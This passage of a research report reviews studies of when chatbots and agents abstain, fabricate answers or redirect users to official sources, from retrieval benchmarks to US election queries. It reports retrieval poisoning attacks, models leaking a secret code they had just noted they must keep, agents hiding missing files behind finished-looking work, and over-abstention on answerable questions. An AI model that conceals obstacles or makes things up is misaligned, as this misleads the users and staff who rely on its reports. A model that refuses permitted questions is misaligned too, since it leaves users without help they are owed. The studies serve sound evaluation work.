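Setiawan confirmed this with Llama on Natural Questions by giving the second check the true answer in place of the model's memory. The share of correct answers lost fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, and the check still caught almost all of the misleading passages. This isn't a practical fix, because it requires already knowing the true answer.

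The model's memory and the passage can also contain the same mistake, and then neither check finds a conflict. A conflict also doesn't always mean that the passage is false in the way the benchmark assumes. For a question about who the president of India is "in present time", the benchmark's correct answer is Ram Nath Kovind, who left office in July 2022. A model that remembered his successor would disagree with a passage the benchmark treats as correct, and the benchmark would count its caution as an error.

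Checking the documents' answer against the model's memory would hardly help the library, which would do better to delete the old price list. The model was never trained on the card fee, so it would either return "I don't know", and the software would keep the $3 from that list, or return a made-up figure that could conflict with a correct page.

People sometimes plant false passages on purpose. Setiawan cites an experiment in which attackers added five specially written passages per question to a chatbot's document collection and got the answer they wanted over 90% of the time. A library that lets the public edit some of its pages would be exposed to this kind of attack as well as to errors from old price lists.

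### Ambiguous and contradictory documents

Setiawan's misleading passages never contradict the passages around them, but real documents often contradict each other. One study he cites found conflicting information in roughly a quarter of the sets of passages retrieved from the web. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to this and other flaws. It uses "refusal" for what this report calls abstention.

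The researchers began with 200 questions that leading models could answer. Half came with one Wikipedia passage each, and half came with ten passages, some of them irrelevant. Four language models then introduced flaws, each time following one of 176 written instructions for specific changes to the question or the text. The researchers kept a change only if all four models approved it. This produced about 1,600 test cases with one passage and 1,500 with ten. A human expert checked 180 cases from each set and accepted 93% of those with one passage and 88% of those with ten.

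The recipes cover six kinds of flaw:

- The question or text is ambiguous, such as a question about "the bat" when the text mentions both an animal and a baseball bat.
- The text contradicts itself, for example by giving a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million.
- A necessary fact is missing.
- The question assumes something false, such as that the company had a division on Mars.
- The text has the wrong level of detail, such as two individual salaries when the question asks for the average of fifty.
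- The question asks for an opinion or prediction, and the text contains only facts.

Each kind comes in three strengths. The mildest leaves the question answerable, and the other two call for abstaining.

The test prompt elaborates on the usual instruction. It tells the model to answer only if the passages alone support a complete answer, although the model may reason and do basic arithmetic with what they contain. Google later gave similar advice for Gemini 3. If the model can't answer, it must reply with only a code for the kind of flaw. An abstention counts as correct only if the code is right.

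By this standard, Claude Sonnet 4 did best with one passage, abstaining for the right reason on 73.0% of the unanswerable questions. With ten passages, DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 36.1%.

These figures overstate how often the models fabricated answers. When given one passage, the Claude models answered only about 11% of the questions they should have declined. So in more than half of its errors on unanswerable questions, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer but gave the wrong code.

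A chatbot that declines to answer can still mislead a user by giving the wrong reason. Muhamed and colleagues found that models tend to report missing information whatever the real problem is. If the library's chatbot found fees of $5 and $7 but said that the pages don't list a fee, the visitor would miss two useful figures and the staff might never learn that the pages list different fees.

Some of the distinctions are debatable, though. When a text gives two salaries and the question asks for the average of fifty, many people would say information is missing. The prompt ranks the codes for cases that fit several, and a model that misapplies the ranking loses the point. Models did worst on the category for such questions. With one passage, none scored above 31% on it, compared with 76% to 98% for plainly missing information.

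### Needless abstention on slightly flawed questions

The mildest flaws show how easily a model gives up on a question it could answer. These results are for one passage:

| Model | Abstained on answerable questions | Answered unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% |
| Claude models | 32% to 42% | about 11% |
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% |

GPT-4o abstained on nearly 96% of the unanswerable questions, the highest rate of these models, but it also abstained on more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. It gave the right reason for only 54% of its correct abstentions. The models that abstained on the most unanswerable questions generally also abstained on the most answerable ones, which suggests that the models differed more in how readily they abstained than in how well they could tell which questions were answerable.

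GPT-4o's 62.8% is its false abstention rate on answerable questions with small, deliberate flaws, so it isn't the rate for ordinary questions. But real documents have small flaws too. If one of the library's pages says "replacement card" and another says "new card", a visitor would want the chatbot to recognize that they mean the same thing. The prompt's detailed description of six reasons for abstaining may also have led the model to look for them and abstain more often.

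With ten passages, some models made the opposite error. Amazon's Nova Premier answered 54% of the unanswerable questions, though it also gave the best answers to the answerable ones. Deployers may retrieve more passages to avoid missing the right page, but the extra text could make a flaw in one passage harder for the model to detect.

Having models reason before answering helped little. When Muhamed and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4 use up to 4,096 tokens to reason, its refusal accuracy improved by less than one percentage point, and it answered slightly fewer of the answerable questions correctly. Setiawan also found little gain from asking models to reason first, and most of that gain came from one model, Phi. Llama answered 74.3% of the misleading Natural Questions whether or not it was asked to reason first.

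### How far the small-model results carry over

Setiawan's three models have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters and are well behind what a company would use in late 2026. He limits his conclusions to such models. The results for missing evidence probably carry over to larger models to a different degree than the results for false evidence.

Small and large models both recognise plainly missing evidence fairly well. Setiawan's models almost never answered without it, and the much larger models that Muhamed and colleagues tested in 2025 did best when evidence was missing. Joren and colleagues found many more wrong answers when the text was insufficient, but those texts often contained part of the answer, whereas Setiawan removed the supporting passages completely. A chatbot is more likely to make up the lost-card fee from a page about lost books than from a page about opening hours.

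Some newer models handle missing evidence poorly. Qwen3 32B, for example, denied that copper horse armor existed. Size alone doesn't reliably predict how well a model will do, either. Muhamed and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstained for the right reason about three times as often as the 8-billion version. But in the older Qwen 1.5 family, refusal accuracy stayed below 17% at every size up to 72 billion parameters. How a developer trained the model seems to matter more.

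Larger models, however, can recognise more false passages because they know more. In one of Setiawan's altered passages, Jaime Jarrín, a baseball broadcaster, has become president of India. A current frontier model would very likely notice the error, so Setiawan's 41.6% shouldn't be treated as an estimate for such a model on well-known facts.

However, a model may notice an error and still not act on it. Earlier research that Setiawan cites found that the leading models of the time readily accepted a coherent passage even when it contradicted what they had learned. A model that obeys "answer only from the documents" more strictly might accept such passages more often. Another study he cites found that prompts urging scepticism helped capable models resist planted falsehoods, so a deployer could add a line asking the model to point out when a document conflicts with what it learned in training.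 But the training data may be older than the document, and the chatbot might then wrongly warn visitors that the library's new director isn't the director.

A larger model has no advantage on facts that only the deployer knows. It can't infer from general knowledge that the library's card fee went up from $3 to $5. If the search returns only the old price list, even the most capable model available will give the wrong fee while following its instructions.

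### When a file is missing or a tool fails

An AI agent can open files, run programs and search the web to finish a task, and any of these steps can fail. If it tries to open a file that doesn't exist, the computer normally returns an error message. That is much clearer evidence that something is missing than a chatbot gets from reading five related passages that software has selected for it, but the agent may still not tell the user.

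OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety tests, described two tests of what models do when the information they need is missing. In one, researchers asked questions about charts from scientific papers but removed the charts. OpenAI's earlier model o3 still answered confidently roughly 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In the other, they disabled tools such as web browsing or made them return errors, then checked whether the model invented the information it had failed to get. GPT-5 again did much better than o3.

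OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. The improvement therefore shows the effect of training rather than of a line in a system prompt. It also shows how badly a capable model can behave without such training, since a missing image is about as obvious as missing evidence can be.

OpenAI has continued to test for this. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a broken search tool among its tests of whether the model deceives users. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is something that prevents the model from doing its work. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has the same heading.

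In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that its two November models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

OpenAI also reported that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Prompting seems to work here on a current frontier model, but the instruction has an unusually clear trigger. The model has to report an event it has already encountered, rather than estimate its confidence or decide whether a passage is true. The result comes from OpenAI's own tests, and developers who use the same models outside Codex can't assume that their agents will have the same instructions.

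This kind of omission differs from the fabrications in the earlier tests. Suppose a librarian asks an agent to make a leaflet from a file called "fees 2026", and the file is missing. The agent copies the $3 fee from last year's leaflet and reports that the new one is ready, without mentioning that the file was missing. The agent didn't invent the fee, and every sentence in its report may be true. A test designed only to catch made-up facts could miss the problem. The librarian could miss it too, because the leaflet looks the same whichever file the fee came from.

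Telling the agent to stop whenever it lacks something would prevent this but make it much less useful. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, it continues with sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before making consequential decisions. This is reasonable, but it depends on the model's judgement of what is routine. The agent might consider last year's fee a sensible assumption even though the librarian is going to print it on 500 leaflets.

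An instruction for an agent can therefore separate continuing from reporting. The library could use something like this, which nobody has tested:

> If you can't open a file or use a tool that the task depends on, say so at the start of your report, even if you found another way to finish. Name what was missing and what you used instead. Don't present a figure from an older file as current.

The agent may still make the leaflet, so the instruction does little harm when the substitute is fine. It doesn't help when a file opens normally but contains the wrong fee.

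## How other rules, user pressure and long conversations weaken the instruction

The library's system prompt would contain other instructions besides the one to abstain. Staff might also want the chatbot to be friendly, keep replies short and never leave a visitor without help. Visitors make demands too, and by the tenth question the system prompt is far back in the text the model reads. Most experiments on abstention use one instruction and one question, so they may overstate how well the instruction works in real conversations.

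### An order always to answer

Kumar (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, tested the most direct conflict, an order not to abstain. Kumar, an independent researcher working alone, gave 11 models 291 tasks of three kinds:

- In 133 tasks, the model had to answer multiple-choice questions and decline those that had no answer.
- In 33 tasks, the request was ambiguous and the model should have asked what it meant.
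- In 125 tasks, the model had to check a draft solution for errors.

In some conditions, Kumar added an order that ruled out the cautious response. For the multiple-choice questions, Kumar told the model to pick a letter and not to "claim insufficient information". For the other tasks, Kumar told the model not to ask for clarification or said that the draft solution was correct.

He had set out to study threats, so some conditions also had a system message threatening the model with, for example, shutdown or replacement. The threat alone changed accuracy by less than 3 percentage points in every model, but the order lowered accuracy in most models even when the system message was harmless. The table gives accuracy across all three kinds of task for six of the models. Its last column comes from a separate run with its own baseline.

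| Model | Without the order | With the order | Drop when a threat came with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 57.5% | 16.2 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.3% | 63.3% | 20.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1% | 62.3% | 11.9 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.6% | 70.3% | 30.2 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.8% | 63.3% | 14.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.5% | 82.4% | 1.3 points |

Kumar reports that the order alone made 8 of the 11 models significantly worse. Seven is a safer count, because the result for Gemma 3 27B doesn't meet the stricter standard he used for his main results. The study's total of 67,221 scored replies also overstates the amount of evidence, because each model's 873 replies per condition were three attempts at the same 291 tasks.

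The effect on unanswerable questions was much larger than these averages. DeepSeek V4 Pro declined all of them at baseline but only 15.7% when it received both the order and a threat. The share Gemini 3.1 Pro declined fell from nearly all to 33.3%. DeepSeek's accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed, so the order seems to have lowered its threshold for answering without affecting its knowledge. Kumar gives no separate figures on unanswerable questions for the other six models, so the claim that "8 of 11 models fabricated" goes slightly beyond what he reports.

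The models were following an order that forbade the only correct response, so they could score well only by disobeying. The experiment shows that an order can override a model's ability to recognise an unanswerable question. His term for the result, "cognitive collapse", suggests that the models lost that ability, which the experiment doesn't show.

Kumar put the order at the end of the task, not in the system prompt, and didn't pair it with an abstention instruction. The order therefore competed with the models' default caution, not with a rule like the library's. He argues that lines such as "always provide an answer" are common in real chatbots, but he doesn't count them, and they are milder than his order.

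The basic result is still believable because other researchers rely on it. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) repeats each question a model declined, adding an instruction to always answer, and most models then rarely refuse.

Both Claude models in Kumar's study largely ignored the order. He credits Anthropic's training, but his experiment can't show what caused the difference. Even these models did worse on the ambiguous requests when the order came with a threat. Haiku 4.5 dropped 14 points and Sonnet 4.6 dropped 20, though these figures are rough because there were only 33 such tasks. If they hold up, a library chatbot told to answer everything might stop asking what "it" is when a visitor writes "How long can I keep it?"

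The library can avoid the conflict by changing "Never leave a visitor without an answer" to "Never leave a visitor without a next step." A referral to the front desk satisfies the new rule.

### A demand for short replies

In tests by Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, even an instruction to be brief led many models to accept more false claims than a neutral prompt did. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which gave 17 models questions based on satirical articles and misleading posts. Asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National won the elections, one model described a confidential agreement between France and Italy that didn't exist.

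Prompts demanding brevity significantly weakened resistance to such questions in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. All three Claude models were among the 11. Later Claude models resisted an order to answer in Kumar's study, but that doesn't guarantee resistance to a demand for brevity.

Dora (2025) explains in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's summary of the results, that a good rebuttal needs space. That makes sense for a conspiracy theory, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the judges also accepted a reply that the model knew of no such event, which takes only a few words.

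Part of the apparent effect of brevity may come from wording that resembles a mild version of Kumar's order. Three of the four brief prompts in English told the model that it "must answer" the question, compared with one of the four neutral prompts. Le Jeune and colleagues don't report results for each prompt, so readers can't compare brief prompts with and without that phrase.

Giskard's December 2025 follow-up, *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025), reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted false claims little or no better than models from 18 months earlier. Reasoning models were better at rejecting a false claim that a user stated openly, but not at noticing one hidden in a question. The follow-up didn't retest brevity, so whether it still makes models worse at resisting false claims is unknown.

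Brevity can also make a correct admission of ignorance misleading. If the library's chatbot shortens its reply to "No replacement fee listed", a visitor could easily read this as "no replacement fee". The library could ask for short replies but require a full sentence about anything the chatbot couldn't find.

### Users who insist

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of how people respond to such replies, found that users may prefer a wrong answer to none, which would give them a reason to push back when a chatbot says it doesn't know. Seeing the system decline some questions also didn't make them trust its definite answers more. Users may therefore give a chatbot little credit for admitting ignorance, and companies that train models on user ratings may end up discouraging it.

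A user's tone can influence a model even without an explicit demand. Le Jeune and colleagues presented false or controversial claims with varying confidence, from "Could it be true that…" to "I firmly believe that…". Confident wording made 10 of the 17 models significantly worse at rejecting or doubting the claims, by up to 15%. The Claude and Llama models showed no significant effect. For the library, the equivalent is a visitor who writes "I know the card costs $3, I just need to know where to pay."

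A user's insistence can also make some models abstain more often. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested models that answer from search results, with a claim already present in the conversation. When the evidence was neutral, a user insisting on the claim raised abstention by 41 percentage points in gpt-oss and 21 points in Qwen3.5. It made almost no difference in Gemma, and Nemotron almost never abstained in any condition.

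The increase doesn't necessarily mean that pressure makes models more careful. The insisting user asked the model to confirm a claim, and the scoring counted "I can't confirm that" as an abstention. The result may not carry over to a user who demands a missing answer, as in "Just tell me the fee," because that user gives the model no claim to doubt.

More worryingly, abstention in that study fell without any user pressure when the claim appeared as a confident earlier reply from the assistant. The drop was 32 points in Gemma and 7 points in gpt-oss. If the library's chatbot invents the $5 fee once, that reply may make it less likely to admit ignorance when the visitor asks again.

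A user who disputes an "I don't know" is sometimes right, as with some of the true-or-false puzzles that models marked "Unknown" in the study by Ling and colleagues. In a software analysis of the reasoning behind those replies, 41% pointed to the right answer and 37% to the wrong one, so pressure can lead a model to either answer. Pressure is less likely to help with the card fee, because far more than two prices are possible.

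Giving a labelled guess is different from giving in to pressure. If a visitor asks for a rough idea and the chatbot replies "I don't have the fee, but many libraries charge a few dollars", it hasn't presented a specific fee as fact. The library may still prefer to forbid such estimates, because visitors tend to remember the number and forget the warning. If so, its prompt should say so explicitly.

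### Ranking the deployer above the user

Model developers try to settle such conflicts by training models to rank instructions by who gave them, which researchers call the instruction hierarchy. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) notes that OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, places developers' instructions above users'. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to rank system instructions first, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool, according to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026). If the library forbids estimates and a visitor asks for one, the model should follow the library's rule.

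Models now follow this ranking fairly often in simple tests, but they vary widely. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the models obeyed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. When the conflicting instruction was in text returned by a tool, such as an email, they followed the higher-ranking instruction 69.6% of the time. Scores across both kinds of conflict ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

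Some requests in the benchmark conflict with a rule without mentioning it. If the system prompt bans the word "example", the user may ask for "a couple of examples". Similarly, a visitor may ask "Roughly what should I bring?" instead of telling the chatbot to ignore its instructions. McCauley and colleagues also tried stricter system prompts, some with a scripted refusal. These helped only some models, so a deployer can't assume that firmer wording will help its own chatbot.

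Some other models don't follow the ranking at all. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) sorted eight models into three groups: those that favoured the system prompt, those that favoured the user, and those that favoured neither. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, larger models gave more weight to the system prompt.

When the user's instructions conflicted with the system prompt, Llama 3.1 8B usually obeyed the user. Its internal activity indicated which instruction it would follow. By adjusting that activity, the researchers raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% in a test of four conflicts.

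Explaining in the prompt which instructions take priority seems to do little. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, IHEval, in which models did much worse when instructions conflicted, and stating the order of priority helped little. Claims of authority may have more effect. *Who is In Charge?* describes research in which models often ignored the formal ranking but complied strongly with cues of authority or expertise. A visitor who writes "I work at the front desk, so you can give me the figure" might get it when an ordinary request would not.

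The models that grade other models can have the same weakness. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that AI judges often preferred replies that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt. On examples from IHEval, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A developer who used such judges to choose which replies to reward could accidentally train a model to obey users over the system prompt.

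A library can learn less from these benchmarks than their scores suggest, because many of their rules concern wording, format or style. *How Language Models Choose Sides* uses only rules of this kind, which software can check exactly. *IH-Benchmark* comes closer to testing abstention by checking whether a model will lie, omit facts or invent content when a user asks it to. But a model that refuses to invent facts on request could still invent them when nobody asks.

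The ranking also doesn't address the chatbot's own earlier mistake, because the "$5" isn't an instruction that the library's rule could outrank.

### Over many turns

*IH-Benchmark* gives each model a single user message. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) tested conflicts that come later in a conversation. They took conflicts from IHEval and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system prompt's rule and the user's request to break it. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Violations generally became more common as more exchanges were inserted, especially for rules about things like word counts and required words.

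The models' written reasoning gives some idea of why. Kariyappa and Suh sorted the violations into three kinds:

- The model overlooked or misstated the rule.
- It mentioned the rule but gave priority to the wrong instruction.
- It reached the right decision and then broke the rule anyway.

Qwen mostly gave priority to the wrong instruction when there were no exchanges in between, but it increasingly overlooked the rule in longer conversations. Claude's violations on security-related tasks were mainly of the third kind. In one of the study's examples, a model noted that it must not reveal a secret code, then wrote pseudocode of its instructions that included the code. A chatbot could similarly reason that the pages list no card fee and still give a fee of $5 in its reply.

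The largest decline came from a test with a single rule. The system prompt told Gemma to answer only in English, and the last message asked for a reply in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time after one harmless exchange and never after eight. This is an extreme case, since the same model broke relatively few rules in the main test, even in long conversations. Gemma also still had access to the rule. When the researchers asked it only whether the latest message conflicted with its instructions, it was almost always right.

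Whether a model abstains may depend more on the content of the earlier turns than on their number. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, conversations of one to nine turns that ended with the same questions. When the earlier questions were all answerable, the model became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable final question as the conversation grew. A mixture also reduced abstention. When the earlier questions were all unanswerable, abstention held steady or rose slightly.

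Earlier replies may work like examples in a prompt. In a separate test of six models, Xie and colleagues measured how two additions to the system prompt changed abstention:

| System prompt | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 50.2% | 71.4% |
| Instruction to consider abstaining | 60.2% | 69.9% |
| Examples of abstention | 63.4% | 69.6% |

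If written examples of abstention make a model abstain more, a run of confident answers could plausibly make it abstain less. This would be a problem for the library because most of its visitors' questions have answers. A visitor might get correct replies about opening hours, parking and renewals before asking about the card fee, and each reply would be another example of answering. Testers who ask about the fee in a new chat wouldn't see this effect.

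The library's software already adds retrieved pages to each question, so it could also repeat a short instruction to abstain each time. Kariyappa and Suh's results suggest that a closer rule is easier to follow, but they didn't test such reminders. A reminder might not help if the model is following the pattern of its earlier answers rather than overlooking the rule.

### Which rules one chatbot followed

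The best evidence from real conversations concerns a chatbot that helped young adults think about their careers, which a randomised trial had compared with a written questionnaire. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) checked all 17,930 turns of the chatbot's conversations against its system prompt. None of the rules examined was an abstention instruction, so the audit can only suggest how well a chatbot might follow one.

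The chatbot ran on GPT-4o in two studies, with a different prompt in each:

| Behaviour | Rule in study 1 | Result | Rule in study 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise or reassurance | Don't overdo it | 84% of turns | Don't give it automatically | 52% of turns |
| Challenging the user | None | 1.1% of turns | Ask gently challenging questions | 1.2% of turns |
| Short replies | Avoid long responses | 24% within two sentences | One or two sentences | 72% within two sentences |

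The firmer wording may have reduced praise, but the two studies also had different participants. Study 1 recruited students, and study 2 recruited a broader sample of young adults online. Even in study 2, the chatbot praised people about as often when they gave a minimal answer as when they described a problem. The instruction to challenge users had no visible effect, and more than half of the participants in study 2 were never challenged. Human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge, but challenges were so rare that this hardly matters.

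Nepal and colleagues conclude that the chatbot followed only rules that someone could check from its output. It didn't always follow those either. The study 1 prompt allowed one question at a time, but the chatbot asked two or more in 39% of its turns.

In study 2, the share of replies within the two-sentence limit fell from 82% early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn. This fits the other evidence that rules weaken over time, but session length may not be the only cause. Sessions averaged about 15 chatbot turns, so the later figure comes only from the longer ones, which may have been more difficult from the start. The chatbot also struggled most in the activity that required three concrete steps with four details each. This is some evidence that heavier demands weaken each rule, though the study didn't vary the number of rules.

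The rule most similar to an abstention instruction was a safety script. If a participant mentioned self-harm, the chatbot had to reply with fixed wording, and it did so in the few cases that arose. Like a good abstention instruction, the script had a recognisable trigger and a definite reply. "Be open about what you don't know" is more like "be gently challenging", because both describe a manner without specifying when it applies.

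The library's rule, "If the pages don't contain the answer, tell the visitor what you couldn't find", is closer to the script. But anyone reading the transcript can see that a participant mentioned self-harm. Staff reading the library's chat logs would see "A replacement card costs $5" and have no reason to suspect a broken rule unless they also checked the pages the chatbot had received and found no fee there.

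## Whether chatbots send people to official sources

The redirect is easier to check than the rest of the library's instruction, because staff can see from the chat logs alone whether the chatbot mentioned the front desk. Staff also need to count redirects separately from admissions of ignorance, because a chatbot can admit ignorance without telling the visitor where to ask, or answer confidently and still link to the fees page.

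The best measurements are of general-purpose chatbots answering questions about voting in the United States. States run US elections under rules that differ and change, and each state has an official election website, so it is clear where a chatbot should send people. These redirects matter more than Claude's referrals to Anthropic's support site, because someone given a wrong deadline can lose their chance to vote.

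### Polling places and everything else

The States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit that supports state election officials, tested the free version of ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results. In September and October 2025, its researchers collected 497 replies about six states, asking only how to register and when the primary and general elections were. The group's report *AI and Elections* (2026) compares these with 402 replies from January and February 2026, nearly all about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. The second round added questions about postal voting, polling places, candidates and vote counting.

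In the first round, 8.2% of ChatGPT's replies and 6.9% of Google's contained a verifiable error. In the second, the researchers found none. This is good news about basic facts, but the two rounds covered different states and questions. Also, judging by the published percentages, about two-fifths of the second-round replies were just lists of links from Google, with no claims to check.

An accurate reply could still leave voters without the website where they could confirm the answer or register. ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 39.4% of its second-round replies, and Google's written summaries did so in 55.6%. Both did far better when the researchers asked for the closest polling place:

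| | Closest polling place | All other questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT mentioned a state election site | 88.2% | 33.6% |
| ChatGPT linked directly to one | 82.4% | 31.5% |
| Google's summary mentioned a state election site | 100% | 50% |
| Google's summary linked directly to one | 66.7% | 26.4% |

The polling-place percentages are based on very few replies, 15 out of 17 for ChatGPT and 9 out of 9 for Google. ChatGPT's gap is still too large to be due to chance.

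According to States United, the chatbots didn't have the voter's address and couldn't match it to a precinct map, so the only responsible reply was to send the voter to the state's lookup tool. When someone asks how to register, a chatbot can write out all the steps without referring them to an official source.

But a model that can't answer can always make something up instead. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), election officials and AI experts judged how five models answered questions about where to vote in seven zip codes. Google's Gemini got six of the seven wrong, often by listing addresses that weren't polling places in that area. OpenAI's GPT-4 also lacked the information, but it declined to list any polling places and gave correct links to official resources.

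The States United study found a similar pattern in ChatGPT's answers about candidates. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about governors' races. Many of these incomplete answers were about Arizona, which had at least nine candidates and was still accepting more. Voters who get incomplete answers need the state's own list, but in nearly every condition tested, none of the answers about candidates linked directly to a state election site. The answers about governors contained an average of 5.6 links to Wikipedia.

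Chatbots seem to refer voters reliably when a question is obviously unanswerable, and much less reliably when they have an incomplete answer. But they may recommend the lookup tool for polling places just because most web pages on the subject probably do. States United describes its study as descriptive, and one question about polling places can't show which explanation is right.

### Google's switch to bare links

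Around 2 February 2026, partway through the second round, Google stopped writing summaries for many of the election questions and instead showed a nine-word line introducing a list of web results. The summaries had averaged about 225 words and 3.7 links, while the lists averaged 9.6 links. Summaries returned on some days later in February.

Mentions of a state election site fell from 55.6% to 0%. This overstates the change, because States United counted a recommendation only if it appeared in explanatory text, and the lists of links had none. In the private browsing sessions, the lists still contained an average of 1.6 links to state government sites. Voters could often reach an official page, but they had no guidance on which of the ten links to open first. However, a chatbot that only lists links can't give voters an invented deadline.

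The researchers asked Google's AI why the format had changed. It mentioned accuracy, hallucinations, publishers' concerns and making AI search easier to monetise. States United treats the last of these as an acknowledgment of commercial motives, but a chatbot's explanation is poor evidence of its maker's motives.

Google's older election policy may be a better explanation. Google announced in December 2023 that it would restrict Gemini's answers about elections, and later applied similar restrictions to AI Overviews. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reported in June 2026 that, in a quick test, Google's default search still left out AI text on elections. Gemini and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, did answer. The February change could have been the old restriction coming back before the primaries, though Google hasn't confirmed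 this.

### Six models in two languages

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit that studies extremism and disinformation, ran a broader test in June 2026 and published it that September as *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). ISD chose ten states, partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute. For each state, it wrote 15 ordinary questions and five loaded ones, such as how many noncitizens vote without getting caught. Six models answered every question once in English and once in Spanish, for 2,400 replies in total.

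| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions: accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Ordinary questions: outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |
| Loaded questions: redirected to official sources | 81% | 69% |
| Loaded questions: no linked source at all | about 3% | about 17% |

The 16-point gap in accuracy came mostly from omissions. Spanish replies tended to have the right basic information but leave out a deadline, an exception or an accepted form of identification. They were about as long as the English replies, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

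On the loaded questions, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 redirected users more than 90% of the time in both languages. Meta's Muse Spark did so 42% of the time in English and 40% in Spanish. An AI model classified the replies, and analysts who checked 5% of them estimated its accuracy at 92% to 100%.

These redirect rates aren't comparable with ChatGPT's 39.4% in the States United study. A user who hints at election fraud gives the model a reason to cite an authority, whereas someone who asks how to register may get only the steps. For the ordinary questions, de la Fuente and colleagues counted a missing redirect as a fault only when the voter needed specifics from an official source, and they don't report redirects separately.

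A citation supports what the chatbot has already said, while a redirect tells the voter to check the official page before acting. A redirect matters most when the chatbot has misread that page or found an old one. Government sites made up 60% of all citations in answers to ordinary questions. The share was 95% for GPT-5.5 and only 38% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, yet these were the two most accurate models.

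Some of the errors would have been hard for a voter to notice. When asked whether Pennsylvania notifies voters of mistakes on their mail ballots, every model wrongly said in at least one language that officials could reject a ballot just because the date on its outer envelope was missing or wrong. A court had ruled otherwise in 2025. Five of the six models said Arizona voters had five business days after the election to fix a mismatched signature, but the 2026 rule allowed five calendar days. De la Fuente and colleagues found that models often gave definite answers when the correct answer was conditional or had recently changed. A chatbot that redirects voters only when its confidence is low would have sent few of these voters to the state's website.

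### Which version of the chatbot

Neither study measures how well a chatbot obeys an instruction to send people to official sources. ISD tested five of the six models through developer APIs, which its researchers acknowledge may not include the system prompts and election safeguards in the consumer apps. They tested the sixth, Meta's consumer chatbot, by hand because Meta offered no comparable access.

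States United tested consumer products but didn't establish what their hidden instructions required. The 39.4% figure for ChatGPT could therefore reflect how often it mentions state websites by default, or poor compliance with an instruction to mention them. Measuring compliance would require testing ChatGPT with and without a line such as "Link to the state's election website in every answer about voting."

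Companies and researchers have disagreed since early 2024 about whether chatbots send people to official sources. Proof News and a research group at the Institute for Advanced Study put 26 questions to five models through APIs, and experts judged 51% of the 130 replies inaccurate. A Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because Meta's Llama 2 model was for developers. He wrote that the public would use Meta AI, which had directed users to official resources in most of its replies to the same questions. Proof News responded that voters may unknowingly use the developer versions through other companies' apps.

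The journalists then put six of the questions to the free consumer chatbots. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* gives the results:

| Chatbot | Company's stated policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Direct people to authoritative information | Linked to a federal government page every time |
| Gemini | Restrict answers about elections | Consistently suggested a Google search |
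| ChatGPT 3.5 | Send some procedural questions to CanIVote.org | Never mentioned the site |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Send voting questions to TurboVote.org | Never mentioned the site |

Meta was right that its consumer product behaved differently. But ChatGPT and Claude failed to redirect users in the products where their makers had promised they would. Anthropic said bugs had delayed its election prompt. ChatGPT did give one voter a specific government website and a working phone number, so counting only referrals to the promised address leaves out some useful ones.

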